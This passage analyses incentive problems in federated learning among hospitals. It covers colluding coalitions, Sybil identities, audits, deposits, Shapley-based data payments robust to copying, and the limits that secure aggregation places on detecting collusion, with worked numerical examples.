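If clients can pay each other, the test should compare the coalition's total payoff with its total at the baseline, rather than test each member separately, because a hospital that gains 0.5 from a joint scheme can compensate a partner that loses 0.1. The same applies to hospitals with a common owner.

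All this increases the computation a model requires. A set of n clients can form 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions, counting single clients, which is 31 for five clients, 1,023 for ten and more than a billion for 30. If each of ten clients can game in two ways, a researcher has 59,048 joint departures from honest training to check. Assuming that only small groups can keep a secret reduces the work, because 30 clients can form only 4,525 groups of up to three. If the clients are interchangeable, only the size of the group matters.

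### Payments that a coalition can defeat

Dorner and colleagues' payment rule for competing firms shows how much difference a single partner can make. In the earlier example, each of five firms pays C times its squared distance from the average report, and the other four share the money. A firm that randomly adds 10 to its report or subtracts 10 from it profits only if C is below 1/15.

Suppose instead that several firms secretly share one coin flip and all shift their reports by 10 in the same direction. They know the shift and can remove its effect from the server's average, while the honest firms cannot. (This calculation is not in the paper.)

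| Colluding firms | Gain per colluder from rivals' errors | Net payment per colluder | Value of C that deters them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 60C | Above 0.067 |
| 2 | 12 | 15C | Above 0.8 |
| 3 | 18 | −10C | None |

With two colluders, the payment has to be twelve times as large as with one. With three, the colluders are closer to the average than the honest firms, so the honest firms pay them. Raising C then makes the fraud more profitable. A researcher who tests only single firms would conclude that C = 0.1 is safe.

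### Coalitions that improve the model

Kate Donahue and Jon Kleinberg studied a harmless kind of coalition in two papers from 2021, in which clients divide themselves into groups and each group trains its own shared model. A larger group has more data, but its model may suit each member's patients less well.

Suppose three hospitals each want to estimate the average of some reading among their own patients. Two small hospitals have 25 readings each and a large one has 200. Readings within a hospital have a variance of 100, and the hospitals' true averages have a variance of 2. Each group weights its members by their number of readings. The table gives the expected squared errors under a simple version of Donahue and Kleinberg's model.

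| Arrangement | Error for a small hospital | Error for the large hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alone | 4.0 | 0.50 |
| All three together | 3.3 | 0.52 |
| Small hospitals together, large one alone | 3.0 | 0.50 |
| One small hospital with the large one | 3.6 (the one that joins) | 0.49 |

The third arrangement is stable. The large hospital would like to recruit one of the small ones, but the small hospital would do worse with it than with its present partner. If the two small hospitals leave a federation of three together, everyone's error falls, though an operator who saw them leave might suspect collusion.

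A stable arrangement of clients into groups can have a higher total error than the best arrangement, but Donahue and Kleinberg prove that in their model that error is at most nine times the lowest possible. Clients in the model choose their groups but don't misreport anything, so the result does not cover gaming.

A departing coalition can do more harm when participation has a tipping point. Kim and colleagues extend their participation model by letting a coalition decide together whether its members take part. In the earlier example, participation settles at 80% but collapses to 20% if it falls below 50%. If a coalition of 35% of all hospitals sits out one round, participation drops to 45% and then continues falling to 20%, even if the boycotters go back to deciding individually. If only 25% boycotted, participation would drop to 55% and then recover.

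A large coalition could threaten such a boycott to demand weaker audits. Clients can also coordinate to save a federation. If participation has fallen to 45%, another 10% of hospitals could agree to take part for one round, and participation would recover to 80%.

### Auditing partners together

Greedy audits can miss collusion that the server can detect only by comparing both partners' records, as in the earlier example of a joint fraud. Such collusion also weakens random audits. If the server audits four of 20 hospitals at random, each hospital has a 20% chance of being audited, but a particular pair has only a 3.2% chance of both being audited. With eight audits, that chance rises to 14.7%. Auditing therefore has increasing returns here, since doubling the number of audits makes detection more than four times as likely.

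If the operator can guess who might work together, for example from ownership records, it can divide the hospitals into ten likely pairs and audit two at random. A colluding pair then has a 20% chance of being caught with the same four audits. If the guess is wrong and the partners are in different pairs, the chance falls to 2.2%, so the operator may also want to select some hospitals independently.

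Deciding whom to audit can become very difficult when each client has many possible partners. Choosing a fixed number of clients to include as many suspicious pairs as possible is the densest-k-subgraph problem, and no known fast algorithm guarantees any fixed percentage of the best result.

Collusion doesn't always cause this difficulty. If either partner's records reveal the whole fraud, auditing the other partner adds nothing, which fits the assumption of diminishing returns.

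Kim and colleagues base part of their alarm for falling participation on the largest group of clients linked by suspicious similarities. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of clients, so the test that links them needs a low error rate. With 30 clients there are 435 pairs, and a test that wrongly links 1% of them produces about four false links. With 100 clients there are 4,950 pairs and about 50 false links, so each client has one on average. At about that density, even independent false links begin to join clients into large groups. Hospitals that use the same make of scanner could set off the alarm sooner.

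### Letting the number of identities vary

Kim and colleagues fix the number of clients at the start, so no client can open another account. A model of Sybils should treat the owner as the decision-maker and let it choose how many identities to run, while the server has information only about the identities. The owner's payoff is the total for all its identities, minus the cost of running them.

Sybils differ from an ordinary coalition because one participant controls them all and doesn't have to worry about betrayal. Rewards for reporting a partner are therefore useless against them.

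Suppose three of ten clients game the metric and each opens two more identities. There are now 16 apparent clients, nine of them gaming. If all nine send the same value and the server takes an unweighted median, the result is that value. If the server instead weights clients by verified amounts of data, the gaming clients gain no extra influence by splitting their data among more identities.

A simulation in which 56% of clients game would represent this influence correctly but treat the nine identities as separate participants. Only three owners decide whether those identities game, so a penalty that deters one owner removes three gaming identities at once.

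Extra identities can also dilute audits. Five audits among 20 clients give each client a 25% chance of an audit, which was the break-even rate in the inspection game. If one owner adds five identities and the number of audits stays the same, the rate falls to 20%. Gaming then becomes profitable for every client, including those with only one identity.

Dividing rewards equally gives clients the most direct incentive to create Sybils. If ten clients share 100, each receives 10. A client that opens three more identities holds four of the 13 and receives about 30.8. The three extra identities bring in about 20.8, so they are worthwhile if each costs less than about 6.9. At a cost of 6 each, two extra identities would be slightly more profitable than three, because each additional one brings in less than the one before.

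If other clients do the same, nobody benefits. If each extra identity costs 3, there is an equilibrium in which each of the ten clients holds three identities. Each client still receives 10 but spends 6 of it on its two extra identities. This waste would not appear in a model that lets only one client open new identities.

### Paying for copied data

Paying clients by their contribution doesn't remove the problem. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) gives an example with two sellers who offer identical data. Under the Shapley value, each receives half the payment. If one seller offers a second copy under another name, each of the three identical datasets earns a third, so that seller receives two thirds of the payment even though the extra copy adds nothing to the buyer's model.

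Their remedy reduces the payment for each item according to how similar it is to the others. With one choice of discount, the copier's payment falls from 18% to 9% of the total when it adds the copy, so copying no longer benefits it. But the other seller's payment falls from 18% to less than 5%, even though that seller did nothing. Honest hospitals with similar patients would also lose money under this rule.

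Agarwal and colleagues prove that if sellers are anonymous, no rule that meets the other Shapley fairness conditions can both pay out the full amount and make copying unprofitable. In their example, three identical items from three honest sellers look the same to the market as two from a copier and one from an honest seller. If the market treats identical items equally and pays out everything, each item must earn a third of the payment in both cases. The copier therefore receives two thirds, compared with half without the copy.

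Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, analyse a wider class of payment rules when contributions have diminishing returns. They prove that copying never lowers a client's Shapley payment and moves it towards what the client's data would be worth alone. This is because, with more copies, one of them is more likely to join before the other clients, when its data add the most.

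In the earlier Shapley example, hospital A's data add 60 points of accuracy on their own and 20 when added after hospital B's, while B's data add 50 on their own and 10 after A's. The table compares payments under Shapley, leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value, which gives every possible group of other clients equal weight.

| Payment rule | A: no copies | A: one copy | A: nine copies | B: no copies | B: one copy of A | B: nine copies of A |
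|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 40 | 46.7 | 56.4 | 30 | 23.3 | 13.6 |
| Banzhaf | 40 | 40 | 0.8 | 30 | 20 | 10.0 |
| Leave-one-out | 20 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Copying benefits A only under the Shapley value, which matches the general result Han and colleagues prove. They define a rule as robust if copying doesn't raise the copier's total payment. That definition doesn't protect B. Under the Banzhaf value, A can make one copy without losing anything and reduce B's payment by a third, which a hospital competing with B might consider worthwhile.

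Leave-one-out protects B in this example, but it pays nothing to either of two honest hospitals with identical data. Han and colleagues also construct a robust version of the Shapley value that gives less weight to small groups. Under this rule, a single copy would reduce A's payment to 26.7 and B's from 30 to 15.

Clients can disguise copies by making small changes to them. Han and colleagues show that this brings little extra money if each disguised copy adds almost nothing to a group that already contains another copy. For example, if each of four near-identical identities adds at most half a point, the disguise is worth at most two points.

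Like Agarwal and colleagues, they assume that exact copies don't change the model's accuracy. This is reasonable for a trainer that can ignore duplicate data, but it does not hold in a federation that gives every identity equal weight. A hospital that sends the same update under three names triples the update's influence and pulls the shared model towards its own patients. A model of Sybils in federated learning therefore has to calculate their effect on both the payments and the training.

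*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) achieves robustness through a market with many participants and new ways of valuing a group's data, without an explicit discount for similarity.

### Deposits and new names

A client's ability to abandon its identity also limits how severely the server can punish it. In the inspection game, a sanction of 0.8 and an audit rate of 25% just cancel a gain of 0.2 from gaming. But if a client that is caught can refuse to pay and return under a new name, the official fine has no effect. When new names are free and the server holds no unpaid rewards, the client loses only its deposit. With a deposit of 0.5, its expected loss is 0.125 per round, which is less than the 0.2 it gains, so gaming remains profitable.

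The deposit must be at least the gain from gaming divided by the chance of getting caught, or 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8 here. At an audit rate of 5%, it would have to be 4, or four rounds' pay for an honest client who earns 1 per round. Honest clients may find it hard to raise that much, and they could lose it if wrongly accused.

A refundable deposit does less to discourage extra identities. In the example of ten clients sharing 100, suppose each identity needs a deposit of 20 and borrowing that money costs 5%. Each identity then really costs only 1, so opening three more is still very profitable. A non-refundable entry fee discourages extra identities and makes it expensive to return after expulsion, but honest clients lose the money too.

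The server can also pay newcomers less until they have built up a record. If clients normally earn 1 per round but receive 0.8 in each of their first four rounds, a client that replaces its identity loses 0.2 per round, or 0.8 in total, the same as losing the deposit above. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick proved that when people can change their names freely and sometimes make mistakes, no equilibrium of their repeated game supports much more cooperation than one in which newcomers accept poor treatment. Honest newcomers therefore also earn less because other people can start again under new names.

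Friedman and Resnick also discuss entry fees, which allow newcomers to be trusted immediately but exclude people who would earn too little to cover the fee. They also propose a free pseudonym that nobody can replace. An intermediary would issue one per person, using encryption so that it could not link the pseudonym to the person's name.

### Who can verify an identity

John Douceur, who introduced the term in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), argued that without a trusted authority to certify identities, a system can prevent Sybils only under unrealistic conditions. The system might ask every client to solve a computing problem, but a participant with ten times the computing power of the weakest client the system accepts could pass as ten clients. If the system tests clients at different times, the participant can reuse the same computers for each test and run any number of identities.

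A federation of hospitals can have such an authority, since the server's operator can check registrations and sign contracts. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya point out that a central server has information about all the participants, whereas no single point in a decentralised design does. But even a perfect register of organisations may not show who makes the decisions. A company that owns five hospitals could register each of them legally and give all five the same instructions. To model incentives, the operator would need to know which participants share an owner, as well as their names.

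Reputation could replace some of this checking, but false identities can recommend each other. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms*, proved that a reputation system cannot resist this if it relies only on the pattern of recommendations and treats all participants alike. A participant can create false identities that copy the whole pattern, including one in the same position as the most trusted participant.

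Systems that start from a participant known to be honest can do better. Suppose trust flows outwards from the server, and a client has received three units of it. No matter how many identities the client creates or how strongly they recommend each other, none of them can receive more than three units. This limits each identity's score, but if the server pays every identity with a score of three, the client still benefits from creating a hundred of them.

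### What secure aggregation hides

Several of these defences compare individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents by hiding them from the server. In a simple version, two hospitals with updates of 5 and 3 agree on a secret random number, 17. The first sends 5 + 17 = 22 and the second sends 3 − 17 = −14. The server adds these to get the total, 8, without learning either update.

A server that sees only the total of its clients' updates can't tell whether four clients sent the same update, so it can't reduce payments for similarity or test pairs of updates for collusion. Research on attacks has found that coordinated identities can get past some filters that stop a single attacker. Defences that look for unusually similar updates need to see each update separately. Registration and entry fees still work, but deposits deter gaming less if the server has no evidence about whom to fine.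 Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully model secure aggregation.

The server could divide 30 clients into six groups of five and look only at each group's total update. It could then identify a suspicious group, though not the client responsible. But smaller groups make it easier for someone who controls Sybils to recover an honest client's update. If one owner controls four of the five identities in a group and learns the group's total, they can subtract their own updates to get the fifth client's. With all 30 clients in one group, the owner would need to control 29 identities.
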